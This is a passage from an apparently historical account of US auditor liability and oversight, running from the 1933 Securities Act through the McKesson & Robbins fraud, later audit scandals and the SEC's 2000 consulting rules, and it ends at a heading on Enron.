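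Section 11 of the 1933 Act removed this protection for registration statements. Anyone who acquired the security could sue, including someone who bought it second-hand on the stock exchange. The buyer had to prove that the certified part contained a material misstatement or omission, and that the accountant had consented to be named. The buyer did not have to prove that he had relied on the accounts or even read them. The accountant could defeat the claim by proving that the buyer knew the truth when he bought. Section 14 voided any agreement by buyers to waive these rights.

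The Act let investors seek compensation for errors in a document they had never read. George O. May, the Price, Waterhouse partner who had opposed the requirement, admitted in a 1933 letter that an investor who relies on specific statements in a prospectus is "a comparatively rare bird". Most buyers trusted the company or the bank selling the issue. If the Act had required proof of reliance, few of them could have sued, even though a false balance sheet could have raised the price they all paid.

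Soon after the 1933 Act passed, William O. Douglas, a law professor who later chaired the SEC, and his co-author Bates wrote an article about it, which Wiesen quotes. They said the Act gave buyers of securities at least as much protection as the creditor in Ultramares had sought without success. Cardozo had thought so large a change was a matter for legislation, and Congress passed the Act two years after his opinion in that case.

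### The defense of reasonable investigation

An accountant could escape liability by proving that he had investigated reasonably and that he believed the statements on reasonable grounds. In the earlier example of a company that claims $40 million in cash, an accountant who wrote to the bank and received a skillful forgery in reply would have a fair chance with this defense, while one who copied the figure from the company's ledger would have very little. The accountant lost if the evidence was evenly balanced, because he had to prove that he was careful, whereas ordinarily the person suing has to prove that the defendant was careless.

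Gordon warned accountants that a judge or jury would decide whether their work had been reasonable. An accountant could testify about normal practice and bring colleagues to support him, but the court could still find that practice inadequate. The original Act required the same care as a trustee must take, a standard nobody had applied to accountants before. Gordon advised them to work as though the money belonged to a widow or a child in their care.

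Directors and underwriters (the banks that bring an issue to market) were also liable under section 11. They had to investigate the registration statement's claims about matters such as the company's factories and contracts, but they could rely on the accountant as an expert for the certified figures, without investigating them. The company itself was liable however careful it had been.

A lawyer for investment bankers had made the practical case for this arrangement in the Senate, asking which of the senators, if he sat on a company's board, could check thousands of debts owed by customers all over the world. An accountant could at least test a sample. The final Act partly allowed directors to avoid liability by relying on an accountant's statement, as the Senate committee had feared, but it gave investors a claim against the accountant in return.

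Directors were never fully protected. A director who knew that the company had borrowed its $40 million for a single day to impress investors could not rely on a certificate that left this out.

### How much the accountant would owe

The original penalty was severe. An investor who still held the security could return it and demand back the price he had paid, with interest, less any dividends. Gordon imagined a company that sells $1 million of stock after its accountant leaves $100,000 of debts out of its accounts. Had the accounts been correct, the stock would have sold for $900,000. A slump then cuts its value to $100,000. If all the original buyers return their stock, the accountant pays $1 million for shares worth $100,000, and loses $900,000 over an error that inflated the price by only $100,000.

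Felix Frankfurter, the Harvard professor who had recruited the Act's drafters, defended this result in *Fortune*. He thought it was practically impossible to separate the loss a misstatement had caused from other losses, and unfair to make the injured investor try.

In 1934 Congress kept Frankfurter's point that investors should not have to separate the losses a misstatement caused from their other losses, but it let defendants do so. Under section 11(e) as amended, an investor can claim the difference between what he paid for the security and what he sold it for or, if he still holds it, its value when he sues. The defendant can reduce the claim by proving that part of the fall had nothing to do with the misstatement.

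Say that a buyer pays $20 for a newly issued share and sells it at $12 before suing:

20 − 12 = 8 dollars a share claimed

The accountant shows that shares in similar companies fell by 15% over the same period, and the court accepts that $3 of the loss came from the general decline:

8 − 3 = 5 dollars a share owed

If the accountant cannot prove where the $3 came from, he owes the full $8. Damages are also calculated from no more than the public offering price. Someone who paid $25 on the exchange for a share first offered at $20, and sold it at $12, has lost $13 but can claim at most $8.

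Damages of $5 a share on an issue of 100,000 shares would come to $500,000, more than 800 times the $600 that Colonel Carter had given the Senate as a typical yearly audit fee. The directors and the company might owe the same money, but the company would often be bankrupt by then, and under the original scheme an investor could collect the whole sum from any one defendant.

The 1934 amendments softened section 11 in other ways. Congress replaced the trustee standard of care with that of "a prudent man in the management of his own property". It cut the time limit for suing from two years after discovery to one, and the overall limit from ten years to three. It also required proof of reliance from anyone who bought after the company had published earnings for a full year after registration, since the newer results would presumably have influenced the price.

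Directors also had less to prove after 1934. Originally, a director had to prove that he had reasonable grounds to believe the certified accounts were true. After the change, he had to show only that he did not believe they were false and had no reasonable grounds to believe so. The law professor Ernest Folk, whom Wiesen cites, thought that this change and the new standard of care altered nothing of substance and were meant to calm a terrified investment community.

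Starkey complained that the amendments did more for directors than for accountants, and that the Acts still penalized people who made honest mistakes for losses those mistakes had not caused. He was right about the directors, but his second complaint was largely out of date for section 11. In Gordon's example, an accountant who proved that the slump had caused $800,000 of the loss would now owe $100,000 instead of $900,000. The accountant would still have had to prove this, which Frankfurter thought practically impossible.

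### BarChris and the auditor's questions

For decades, courts gave accountants little guidance on what a reasonable investigation was. The best-known ruling on this came in 1968, when a federal court in New York decided Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in May 1961 and filed for bankruptcy in October 1962. The bondholders sued the directors, the underwriters and the auditor, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co.

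The certified accounts for 1960 contained several errors, including counting as sold a bowling alley that BarChris had not sold to any outside customer. The judge, Edward McLean, considered separately whether each distorted figure was material. BarChris had reported earnings of 75 cents a share when the correct figure was about 65 cents. He thought the lower figure would not have put off a buyer of the bonds, since it still showed the company growing fast. But BarChris had also reported short-term assets of 1.9 times its short-term debts when the true ratio was about 1.6, and he found that error material because lenders care whether a company can pay its bills.

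Peat, Marwick argued in its defense that it had made a reasonable investigation. A senior accountant who was not yet a CPA and knew nothing about the bowling business had done most of the work. Before the registration took effect, he spent about 20 hours checking whether anything important had changed since the end of 1960. BarChris's position had become much worse, but he questioned the company's officers, accepted their answers and, in the judge's words, "did nothing to verify" them.

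McLean said he would not hold accountants to a higher standard than their own profession recognized. The review did not meet even that standard, because the accountant had skipped steps in Peat, Marwick's written program. The underwriters and most of the directors could rely on the firm for the certified 1960 figures, but not for the rest of the registration statement, which they had hardly checked. BarChris's treasurer could not rely on the certificate, because he knew the facts behind the figures.

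The decision shows how the profession's own rules can be used against an auditor. If a firm writes a thorough audit program and then ignores it, the program becomes evidence against the firm. But a court that judges auditors by professional practice can do less when the whole profession omits a useful test, and in the early 1930s it was often hard to establish what professional practice was.

### Yearly reports under the 1934 Act

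A company might sell securities once in twenty years, and its certified accounts would soon be out of date. The Securities Exchange Act therefore required every company with securities on a national exchange to register them and then file annual reports, even if it had sold its shares long before 1933 and never sold another. Most companies whose shares traded only off the exchanges remained outside this system until 1964, unless they had registered a public offering.

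Sections 12 and 13 of the 1934 Act let the SEC require financial statements certified by independent public accountants. The SEC made such rules, so in practice listed companies needed an auditor every year, although the Act itself did not order yearly audits.

May had warned the Senate that this would strain the profession. Nearly all companies ended their financial year on December 31, so accountants would have to do most of the new work in the same few months. He asked for a provision to spread out the work. A carmaker, for example, could sensibly close its books in September or October. Congress let companies choose their own year-ends, and accounting firms went on hiring temporary staff every winter.

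Investors also had a weaker claim over a false statement in an annual report than over one in a registration statement. Under section 18 of the 1934 Act, they had to prove that they had relied on the false statement in buying or selling, and that it had affected the price. A defendant could avoid liability by proving that he had acted in good faith and had not known the statement was false.

| | Common law after Ultramares | 1933 Act, section 11 | 1934 Act, section 18 |
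|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts covered | Any the auditor certified | Those in a registration statement | Those in annual reports and other filings |
| Can an outside investor recover for honest carelessness? | No | Yes | No |
| Must the investor prove reliance? | Yes | Usually not | Yes |
| Who must prove the auditor's state of mind or care? | The investor | The auditor | The auditor |

Henderson, the lawyer in the pair, told accountants that both Acts made them responsible to every investor if they failed to take due care. That was true of section 11 but overstated section 18, which gave an honest but careless auditor a defense. Starkey still advised accountants to take the same care over both kinds of filing, which was sensible because no court had yet interpreted either section. Investors later brought many of their suits under section 10(b), the 1934 Act's general ban on deception, but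 in 1976 the Supreme Court held in a case against Ernst & Ernst that negligence was not enough for liability under that section either.

### A duty to audit before there were settled standards

When Congress made audits compulsory, the closest thing to official guidance on how to do them was a Federal Reserve pamphlet. The Federal Reserve Board had published the first edition in 1917, at the FTC's suggestion and with help from a committee of accountants. The 1929 revision, *Verification of Financial Statements*, gave procedures for manufacturers and merchants but presented them as suggestions.

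Starkey told accountants to treat the pamphlet as a minimum anyway. It was the only document of its kind, so a court deciding whether an investigation had been reasonable would probably turn to it. He advised them to write down their reasons for any departure from it and to keep a daily diary of the audit that they could produce in court. Suggestions for checking a borrower's accounts could thus acquire some legal force, although no one had enacted them.

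Investors could easily overestimate what such an audit covered. According to Starkey, accountants who certified inventory without reservation had checked only the prices and the arithmetic, and accepted the officers' word for the quantity and condition of the goods. Auditors commonly did not count the inventory, and the profession did not require them to attend a count until 1939. The Stock Exchange also understood that an audit of the scope described in the 1929 pamphlet would not normally uncover theft by employees. Large companies relied on their own internal checks to prevent it.

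May's committee and the Exchange had been trying since 1932 to make such limits clearer. The American Institute of Accountants published their correspondence in January 1934 as *Audits of Corporate Accounts*. It popularized the phrase "accepted principles of accounting" and contained a standard form of audit report, in which the auditor stated whether the accounts "fairly present" the company's position in accordance with those principles.

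The form also replaced "we certify" with "in our opinion". Wiesen gives two accounts of the timing, one placing the change in the 1934 form and the other saying accountants dropped "certify" around 1931. The Institute said it wanted readers to see the report as an opinion, not a guarantee. Congress nevertheless used "certified" in both Acts.

May thought the difference mattered for liability, because section 11 penalized an "untrue statement of a material fact", and he doubted that a balance sheet was mostly fact. Even a line such as "land, buildings, plant and machinery, at cost" depended on judgement about what to include in the cost. He thought accounts should be judged on whether they were fair, not whether they were true. This was reasonable for depreciation or the value of a mine, but it does not excuse an auditor who misses an empty bank account. Section 11 also left room for honest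 differences of judgement, since it excused an accountant who had investigated reasonably and believed what he signed.

Sanders, a Harvard accounting professor who had advised the SEC, reports in *Accounting Aspects of the Securities Act* that the SEC decided to specify only the subjects an auditor's certificate had to cover. Some SEC officials had at first wanted to write a standard certificate, but it seemed unreasonable to dictate an auditor's words if he was to be liable for them. Sanders approved of the SEC's similar restraint on accounting methods, under which companies could usually choose a method as long as they disclosed it.

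That policy soon produced the commissioners' most serious disagreement to date. When a company sells a $1,000 bond for $950, the missing $50 is a cost of borrowing, and companies normally charged it against income over the life of the bond. Northern States Power, a utility, avoided this. In 1924 it raised the book value of its property by about $15 million, based on an appraisal by an affiliated company, which created about $8 million of surplus on paper. It then charged its bond costs against that surplus, so about $5 million of costs never reduced its reported income.

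All five commissioners disapproved of the accounting, but in 1934 they voted three to two to let the registration go ahead. The majority thought the accountants had disclosed the treatment fully enough to satisfy the law, and that punishing a company would be unfair when the SEC had issued no rules on the subject. According to the SEC Historical Society's *Accounting Becomes Key*, the chairman, Joseph Kennedy, refused to tell accountants how to do their work and settled for a clarifying footnote, while Robert Healy and Ferdinand Pecora wanted the statement rewritten.

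Three years later, Healy (1937) was still arguing in *The Next Step in Accounting* that an earnings figure produced by improper accounting was itself a misrepresentation, even if a footnote explained it honestly. He had a good case, because such a footnote is useful only to readers who can rework the accounts, and most investors could not.

Healy also showed that an auditor's opinion could be a weak check when the profession had no firm principles. An auditor could disapprove of a client's method and still pass the accounts because some other companies had used it. The Thermoid Company, for example, had also charged the discount on its notes to surplus. Its auditors conceded that this was not "the best accounting practice" but found "sufficient acceptance" for it in certain circumstances. Healy wanted the SEC to issue a few rules based on what most good accountants accepted, particularly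 those who were not "special pleaders for their more lucrative clients".

In April 1938 the SEC gave him part of what he wanted. It announced that it would presume financial statements to be misleading if they followed accounting principles without "substantial authoritative support", even if the company disclosed what it had done. The SEC would still accept disclosure if the principles had such support and it had not already published a contrary view. In effect, the SEC relied on the accounting profession to develop principles but kept the power to overrule it.

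The 1938 policy covered how companies should present their accounts but not how auditors should check them, even though Healy and his colleagues had struggled to define "audit". Starkey had reported in 1934 that some commissioners liked the idea of an official book of audit instructions, but the Institute published its own revision of the Federal Reserve pamphlet in 1936 instead. The SEC's chief accountant, William Werntz, later said that few of its cases had questioned whether an auditor had done a reasonable audit, perhaps because the SEC did not normally know what procedures the auditor had followed.

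## What did the McKesson and Robbins fraud change?

McKesson & Robbins, a drug company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, reported assets of just over $87 million at the end of 1937. About $19 million of that did not exist, although Price, Waterhouse & Co. had audited and certified the accounts. After the fraud was discovered in December 1938, the accounting profession made it normal practice for auditors to attend inventory counts and write to a client's customers to confirm what they owed. The SEC began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed accepted standards. It also recommended that shareholders and outside directors choose the auditor, but did not require this.

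### A drug trade that existed only on paper

The company's president, F. Donald Coster, was really Philip Musica, who had earlier convictions for commercial fraud. Three of his brothers helped him under false names. According to the findings reprinted in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), one was the company's assistant treasurer and another ran shipping and warehousing at its offices in Bridgeport, Connecticut. The third ran the sham firms that the company pretended to trade with.

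The false business dealt in crude drugs, the raw materials of medicines. In the version the brothers used from 1935, McKesson supposedly bought the drugs from one of five Canadian suppliers, which kept them in its own warehouse. A sales agent, W. W. Smith & Company, found a foreign buyer and had the goods shipped straight from Canada. A Montreal banking firm, Manning & Company, paid the supplier and collected the money from the buyer. Smith, Manning and the suppliers were all inventions or fronts, so the brothers could produce every invoice, shipping notice and bank statement themselves. The foreign buyers were real companies, but they had done no such business with McKesson.

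In 1937 the brothers recorded $18.2 million of these sales and a gross profit of $1.8 million. Fake profits have to appear on the balance sheet as some kind of asset. The brothers recorded theirs as $10 million of inventory, $9 million of receivables (debts owed by customers) and only $75,000 of cash.

Coster had started the scheme in the 1920s at Girard & Co., the business he merged with McKesson in 1926. At first he sent real money to fake suppliers and brought most of it back disguised as payments from customers. An accountant working for the bankruptcy trustee found that $24.8 million had left the company in this way and that all but $2.9 million had returned. By December 1938 the false assets came to about $21 million. The missing cash accounted for about a seventh of that, and most of the rest was profit that McKesson had never made.

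Coster shot himself on December 16, 1938, but the real drug business survived. Time's *McKesson Leaves the Court* reported that the company came out of bankruptcy after 26 months with the best sales and profits in its history.

### What the auditors checked

Price Waterhouse spent 21,000 hours on the 1937 audit, according to a summary of the testimony that the American Institute of Accountants (1939) published for its members. The auditors compared the inventory lists with the company's records and checked prices against invoices and trade journals. They wrote to the five Canadian suppliers, who mailed confirmations of the stock they were holding directly to the auditors' offices. The auditors also saw a contract in which W. W. Smith guaranteed McKesson against bad debts of up to $900,000, and a credit report on Smith's parent company in Liverpool.

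The confirmations were forged, and the contract and credit report were forged or worthless. The auditors checked more than 700 balances from the crude drug trade against invoices, shipping notices and payment slips from Manning, all of which were false. Much of the audit therefore consisted of comparing the brothers' documents with one another.

The auditors did not inspect the crude drugs, although until 1935 the stock was supposedly in the company's own warehouse in Bridgeport, where they could have looked for it. They also did not write to the customers. Coster had asked them not to, and they thought it unnecessary because the accounts were foreign, guaranteed and apparently in excellent condition. The foreign drug trade had never had a bad debt, which might have led a more suspicious auditor to question the accounts.

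Letters to customers would have been especially dangerous for Coster. He could answer for five suppliers because his brother controlled their mailing addresses, but the customers were real companies. The false debts made up about 35% of the $25.8 million that customers supposedly owed McKesson. If the auditors had picked ten debts at random, giving larger ones a proportionately greater chance of selection, the chance of picking at least one false debt would have been

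1 − 0.65¹⁰ ≈ 0.99

or 99%. A single reply denying the debt would have been hard for Coster to explain, and so would silence from all ten.

Coster also knew what the auditors would ask for. *Changing legitimacy narratives about professional ethics and independence* (Roberts, 2010) reports that Coster's files contained a copy of Price Waterhouse's "private and confidential" audit instructions. The accountant in charge testified that the firm gave the instructions to McKesson's controller before each audit to show that it was not doing extra work to increase its fee. When the news broke, a Price Waterhouse man said of the crude drug operation, "Why, that's the best-run department in the business," according to Time's *Price, Water-house Pays*.

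The neat paperwork may help explain how the auditors divided their time. The SEC found that they spent about 97% of it on the honest parts of the company, mostly wholesale houses. That left roughly 630 hours for the two units where the fraud took place. Those units accounted for about 30% of the company's reported assets, and nearly three-quarters of those assets were fictitious.

### Was the firm or the profession to blame?

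The SEC held hearings from January to April 1939. The 46 witnesses included 12 accountants from other firms, who testified as experts, and a person who had prepared many of the forged documents. The SEC published a 501-page report in December 1940 and summarized it in *Accounting Series Release No. 019* (1940).

The SEC concluded that the scope of Price Waterhouse's audits had "substantially conformed" to what the profession then considered mandatory. Many accountants already inspected inventory and wrote to debtors, but neither step was compulsory. The profession's main guide, the American Institute of Accountants' *Examination of Financial Statements by Independent Public Accountants* (1936), offered only "suggestions", as the Federal Reserve pamphlet had. The SEC also criticized accountants in general for taking too little interest in their clients' internal controls and for treating a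 confirmed bank balance as evidence that everything else was genuine.

The SEC blamed Price Waterhouse for doing the accepted procedures badly. The auditors had not questioned the employees who supposedly counted the stock. The partner in charge did not know enough about the drug trade, and the firm relied more heavily on temporary staff than comparable firms did. The SEC thought alert auditors would have had many chances over 14 years to notice that something was wrong. It also suggested that auditors look into the officers of an unfamiliar company before taking it on. Such a check might have helped in this case, because the company's president had changed his name after his convictions.

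Price Waterhouse replied that an audit could not be expected to uncover a conspiracy led by the client's president, with helpers inside and outside the company. It argued that such cases were so rare that guarding against them would cost more than it was worth. The SEC answered that auditors should be able to detect gross overstatements whatever the cause. It agreed that checking every transaction would have been little use, because the same staff would only have examined more forged papers when they needed evidence from sources other than Coster.

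The firm also accused the SEC of "the unbridled use of hindsight", in a defense that a PCAOB board member quoted in a 2007 speech. It pointed out that the omitted tests had been optional and that the client had expressly told it to leave some out. It had also warned in writing that its examinations were too limited to reveal manipulation of the accounts. The directors probably never saw this warning. Coster or the controller arranged each audit by letter, the detailed report went to Coster, and most directors did not know what the letters or the reports contained.

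Price Waterhouse had a reasonable point about the rules, because before 1941 the SEC's regulations told auditors not to omit any procedure that independent accountants would ordinarily use. The profession's usual practice therefore set the legal minimum, and it did not include writing to debtors. McKesson had an independent audit every year, as the law required, but each time the auditors left out the test most likely to expose the fraud, because the man committing it had asked them to.

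### The two tests become normal practice

The Institute's council adopted new rules in May 1939, before the SEC had issued its report, and the Institute's members approved a revised version in September. The text appears in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948). Where inventory was a material item, the auditor now had to attend the stock count, watch how the company did it and decide how far to trust the result. He could also ask for test counts. Where customers' debts were a significant part of the assets, he had to write to customers to confirm what they owed, though he could choose how many to contact.

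The committee behind the rules defended existing methods, saying they had proved sufficient "with very few exceptions", and warned that the new tests would cost businesses money. It also stressed that attending a stock count did not make an auditor an expert on the goods. This was fair, since an accountant could see whether a warehouse held any drugs without being able to judge their quality.

Both tests applied only "wherever practicable and reasonable". An auditor of McKesson might still have argued that it was impracticable to write to customers all over the world, or unreasonable when their debts were guaranteed. The inventory rule was similarly weak when an outside warehouse held the goods, because the auditor could normally accept the warehouse's written confirmation. Price Waterhouse had obtained such confirmations from the Canadian suppliers. The auditor had to inquire further only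 if the goods were a significant part of the company's assets. McKesson's Canadian stock would surely have qualified, because it was nearly a quarter of the company's reported inventory, but the rule did not specify what the inquiries should be.

The May version had told auditors to disclose in their reports if they had omitted either test. The committee relaxed this in September because readers were taking such disclosures as criticism of the accounts. An auditor who thought a test impracticable and had no reservation about the accounts could now omit the test without telling the reader.

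### The SEC asks auditors to vouch for their own work

In February 1941 the SEC closed most of this gap with Accounting Series Release 21, which took effect on March 1. An auditor now had to name any normal procedure he had omitted for a significant item and explain why. He also had to state whether the audit followed "generally accepted auditing standards". The SEC distinguished these standards from procedures, such as writing to debtors. The standards also covered whether properly trained people carried out the procedures competently. By this distinction, Price Waterhouse had failed mainly on standards.

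The SEC's draft had referred to auditing standards, "if any". The *Memorandum for American Institute of Accountants* (1941), written a month before the final rule, objected that auditors would have to state as fact what was a matter of professional opinion. It argued that if a jury decided an auditor had skipped an accepted procedure that applied, he would lose however sensible his reasons. This probably overstated the danger, at least under section 11 of the 1933 Act, which still allowed a defense of reasonable investigation. But the memorandum was right that auditors would feel pressure to perform a standard test even when they thought it pointless.

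Commissioner Robert Healy wanted auditors to list exactly what they had and had not done. The SEC's staff argued against him, and the final rule required only a general description of the audit and a list of important omissions. The SEC also dropped the words "if any", although the profession had not yet written down a general set of standards.

The profession took another six years to do so. Meanwhile, auditors declared that they had complied with standards they could not look up in any one place. In December 1946 Wilcox (1946) warned the Institute's members that newcomers might not know its guidance existed, even though they could be expelled for failing to observe accepted standards. The Institute, since renamed the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, published its *Tentative statement of auditing standards* (1947), and members approved the standards in 1948.

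The standards were short and general. An auditor had to be trained, independent and careful. He had to plan the work, supervise his assistants, study the client's internal controls and gather enough evidence to support an opinion. He had to say in his report whether the accounts followed accepted accounting principles. The GAO, which audits the federal government for Congress, later wrote in a summary that "materiality" and "relative risk" underlie all the standards, so auditors should concentrate on large items and those most likely to be wrong. Spending only 3% of an audit on McKesson's crude drug units would be hard to justify under that principle.

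### Who should hire the auditor?

Coster had been able to hire the auditors and limit their work, and the new tests did not stop other executives from doing the same. The SEC accepted that this was normal practice but thought it gave auditors too little independence. It proposed that a committee of directors who were not company officers nominate the auditor and settle the details of the audit, and that the shareholders then vote on the appointment. The auditor would address his opinion to the shareholders, send any other reports to every director, and attend the annual meeting to answer questions. If he did not finish the audit, the shareholders would receive a report explaining why.

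Much of this came from British practice, and the Institute's journal had endorsed having shareholders elect the auditor in 1932. According to Roberts, the profession liked the idea partly because it would regulate companies instead of accountants. But in its 1939 rules the Institute merely observed that some companies let their directors or shareholders choose the auditor. Its only suggestion was that companies appoint the auditor early in the year.

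Samuel Broad, who had chaired the committee that wrote the 1936 guide, told the SEC that having shareholders elect auditors was "not a panacea". He said most shareholders let management cast their votes, so they would presumably confirm whomever management had chosen. The SEC's committee of outside directors partly addressed this problem, but it might not have stopped Coster. McKesson's directors testified that they had never doubted his honesty, and they might well have agreed not to bother the customers. But they would at least have had to make that decision themselves, after reading the auditors' warning about how little the audit could reveal.

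The SEC only recommended these changes. Congress did not require committees of independent directors to hire the auditors of listed companies until 2002, 62 years after the report. Federal law still does not require most companies to hold a shareholder vote on the auditor, or require auditors to attend the annual meeting.

### Should the SEC have written the standards itself?

The SEC considered prescribing the steps of an audit but decided against it. The profession had already adopted the two most important tests, and the SEC saw no reason to expect it to abandon them. Detailed rules might also have held back better methods and forced the same audit on very different companies. The SEC expected that disclosing omitted procedures and having shareholders elect the auditor would maintain standards, but it left itself free to reconsider if "experience should prove the contrary".

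The speed of the profession's response supports this decision. The Institute adopted its new tests five months after the fraud came out, while the SEC took two years to publish its report. A detailed official checklist would also have shown future fraudsters like Coster which documents to forge, a drawback the SEC did not mention.

The weak part of the SEC's reasoning was its reliance on shareholder elections, which the SEC did not require. The PCAOB board member argued in 2007 that by leaving standards to the profession, the SEC had abandoned auditors to pressure from their clients. Firmer official standards would have given auditors a rule to cite when a client resisted. This is partly persuasive, because if writing to debtors had been compulsory in 1937, Price Waterhouse could have told Coster that it had no choice. But a compulsory rule from the Institute would have served the same purpose,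 so the case is better evidence for having binding rules than for having the government write them.

The speaker also traced many later audit failures to the SEC's decision. That link is harder to establish, because in several of those cases the auditors had seen the troubling facts and accepted management's explanation. The SEC nevertheless left auditing standards to the profession for another six decades, until Congress gave the job to the PCAOB.

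## How did later frauds bring supervision of auditors?

Until 2002, nobody outside the accounting profession routinely inspected the work of auditors. Courts and the SEC intervened after a company had collapsed, and the profession answered criticism by promising to supervise itself more closely. After the failures of Enron and WorldCom, two clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors, and required auditors to report on their clients' internal controls as well as on their accounts. Congress and the SEC have since exempted many companies from the report on controls, and in 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB.

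### The Continental Vending footnote

Harold Roth, the president of Continental Vending Machine Corporation, used the company to finance his stock market speculation. Continental lent money to an affiliate, Valley Commercial Corporation, which lent it to Roth. When Continental prepared its accounts for the year to September 1962, Valley owed it about $3.5 million and could not pay, because Roth could not repay Valley. Roth put up securities as collateral, but about 80% of them were Continental's own shares and bonds, which would be worth least if Continental got into trouble.

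Lybrand, Ross Brothers & Montgomery, which the textbook author Robert Montgomery had helped found, certified Continental's accounts. A footnote disclosed Valley's debt and mentioned the collateral, but readers could not tell that the money had gone to Roth or that the collateral was mostly Continental's own securities. Prosecutors charged two of the firm's partners and a manager with conspiracy and fraud. Eight expert accountants testified that professional standards required no further disclosure.

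The trial judge told the jury that this evidence might be persuasive but was not conclusive. The jurors had to decide whether the accounts as a whole were fair and, if not, whether the accountants had acted in good faith. They convicted all three men in 1968, and a federal appeals court upheld the convictions in 1969. The fines totaled only $17,000, and President Nixon later pardoned the men. But accountants could no longer assume that following their profession's rules would protect them.

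In the BarChris case, also in 1968, a judge had declined to hold accountants to a higher standard than their profession's. The two rulings are compatible because the BarChris auditor had failed to find out the facts, while the Continental auditors knew about Roth's borrowing and did not disclose it. Professional practice is a sensible measure of how hard an auditor should look, but it is a poor excuse for hiding what he has found. In 1975 the profession issued a standard on looking for a client's dealings with its own executives and affiliates.

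### Equity Funding and Penn Central

Equity Funding Corporation of America sold life insurance and mutual funds as a package. Its managers also invented policyholders and sold the fake policies to other insurers, which paid a large sum upfront in return for most of the later premiums. For example, an insurer might pay $180 for a policy and expect $90 a year from the second year on. Equity Funding would receive the $180, but a year later it would owe $90 with no real customer paying premiums, so it would invent more customers to raise the money.

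When a former employee exposed the fraud at Equity Funding in 1973, more than half of the policies on the books of its life insurance subsidiary were fake. When the auditors asked to see a policyholder's file, employees stayed late to forge one. As at McKesson & Robbins, the auditors had mostly compared the company's documents with one another. A jury convicted three of them in 1975. A committee of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants concluded that ordinary procedures, properly carried out, would probably have exposed the fraud, although it did suggest that auditors write to policyholders.

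The Penn Central railroad's bankruptcy in 1970 was the largest in America since the 1930s. The SEC investigated the work of its auditor, Peat, Marwick, Mitchell & Co., on Penn Central and four other audits, according to the board member's 2007 speech published by the PCAOB. The auditors' working papers contained many signs that clients were disguising their financial condition. Penn Central's managers had offered elaborate justifications for their accounting, and the auditors had accepted these without asking whether they fitted the facts.

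Penn Central's auditor, Peat, Marwick, had already seen the evidence, so managers could not have hidden the problem by forging more documents. The firm found the problem but did not report it, and DeAngelo's definition of audit quality requires both. Peat, Marwick's 1975 settlement with the SEC included an outside review of the firm's methods, and the whole profession soon adopted such reviews.

### Why peer review never failed a large firm

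Senator Lee Metcalf of Montana opened an inquiry into the profession, and his staff published a study of more than 1,700 pages, dated December 1976. The staff wanted the federal government to set auditing standards and inspect auditors' work. Representative John Moss of California held hearings in the House, and in 1978 he introduced a bill that would have made auditors register with a new supervisory body. The bill never came to a vote.

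The Institute had offered an alternative in 1977. Accounting firms with public clients could join a new section of the Institute, whose members had to undergo a peer review every three years. Accountants from another firm examined the member's procedures and a sample of its audits. A Public Oversight Board of people who did not practice auditing monitored the program. Firms could audit public companies without joining, and the most severe penalty was expulsion from the Institute.

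John Burton, an SEC chief accountant of the 1970s, predicted that people would see peer review as "mutual back scratching". In the program's 25 years, no major firm received an adverse or qualified report, according to the speech published by the PCAOB. The major firms must have gone through about fifty reviews in that time. If each had carried even a 5% chance of a bad report, the chance of fifty clean ones would have been

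0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08

or 8%. One could argue that the largest firms really did have sound procedures, but Andersen received a clean review even after Enron had admitted its accounting errors.

The reviewers found bad audits but tended to accept the firm's explanation that each one was an isolated lapse. They did not pursue risks such as pay schemes that rewarded auditors for selling consulting to their clients. Reviewers had even less reason than auditors to report bad news, because they knew their own firms would be reviewed in turn and they faced no risk of being sued by investors over the review.

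### Bribes, books and illegal acts

In the mid-1970s, more than 400 American companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments totaling over $300 million, many of them bribes to foreign officials. Companies had often paid the bribes from secret funds or recorded them as something else, and their auditors had missed them. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act of 1977 banned such bribes. It also required companies that file reports with the SEC to keep books that accurately reflect their transactions "in reasonable detail" and to maintain internal accounting controls.

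The books requirement has no materiality threshold. A company with $5 billion in sales that records a $50,000 bribe as a consulting fee breaks the law, even though the entry is far too small to affect an auditor's opinion. The controls must give reasonable assurance that the company makes payments only with management's authorization, records them properly and periodically compares its records with its actual assets.

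Nobody had to tell investors whether these controls worked. In 1979 the SEC proposed that managers report on them and that auditors examine the report, but it withdrew the plan the next year after companies objected to the cost. A 1991 law applied the idea to large banks. The following year COSO, a group of accounting organizations, published criteria for judging controls, which gave auditors a definite basis for attesting to them.

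The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 added section 10A to the 1934 Act to deal with illegal acts that auditors discover. An auditor who learns of a likely illegal act must inform the company's management and make sure that the audit committee (the directors who deal with the auditor) knows. The auditor must report to the full board if the act has a material effect on the accounts, management does not remedy it, and the auditor expects to resign or withhold a clean opinion as a result. The board then has one business day to inform the SEC. If it doesn't, the auditor must inform the SEC within another business day, whether or not the auditor resigns.

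Some SEC officials had long argued that auditors owed the public a duty of this kind. But an auditor could avoid the last step by accepting management's remedy or its lawyers' advice that nothing illegal had happened, and few cases reached the SEC this way. The same Act also made it harder for investors to bring fraud suits and limited a careless auditor's share of a joint loss. In 1994 the Supreme Court had already ruled that investors could not sue an auditor merely for aiding a client's fraud. These changes gave auditors less reason to fear a lawsuit if they overlooked wrongdoing, even though they now had a duty to report it.

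### The SEC's compromise on consulting

By 1999 the largest accounting firms earned about half their revenue from consulting, up from 13% in 1981. Arthur Levitt, the SEC's chairman, worried that a firm would go easy on an audit client that might also buy a computer system from it. In June 2000 the SEC proposed to stop auditors from selling most consulting services to their audit clients. Andersen, Deloitte and KPMG fought the plan, and many members of Congress took their side.

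The final rule of November 2000 was much weaker. Auditors could still do part of a client's internal auditing, and could design its computer systems if the client took responsibility for them. In return, companies had to publish what they paid their auditor for the audit, for computer systems and for everything else. The first figures, published in 2001, showed that many large companies were paying their auditors more for other services than for the audit.

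Enron's report was typical in this respect. It showed that the company had paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work in 2000. Investors had these figures several months before Enron collapsed, but could not tell from them whether the money had influenced the audit.

### How Enron hid its losses and debts

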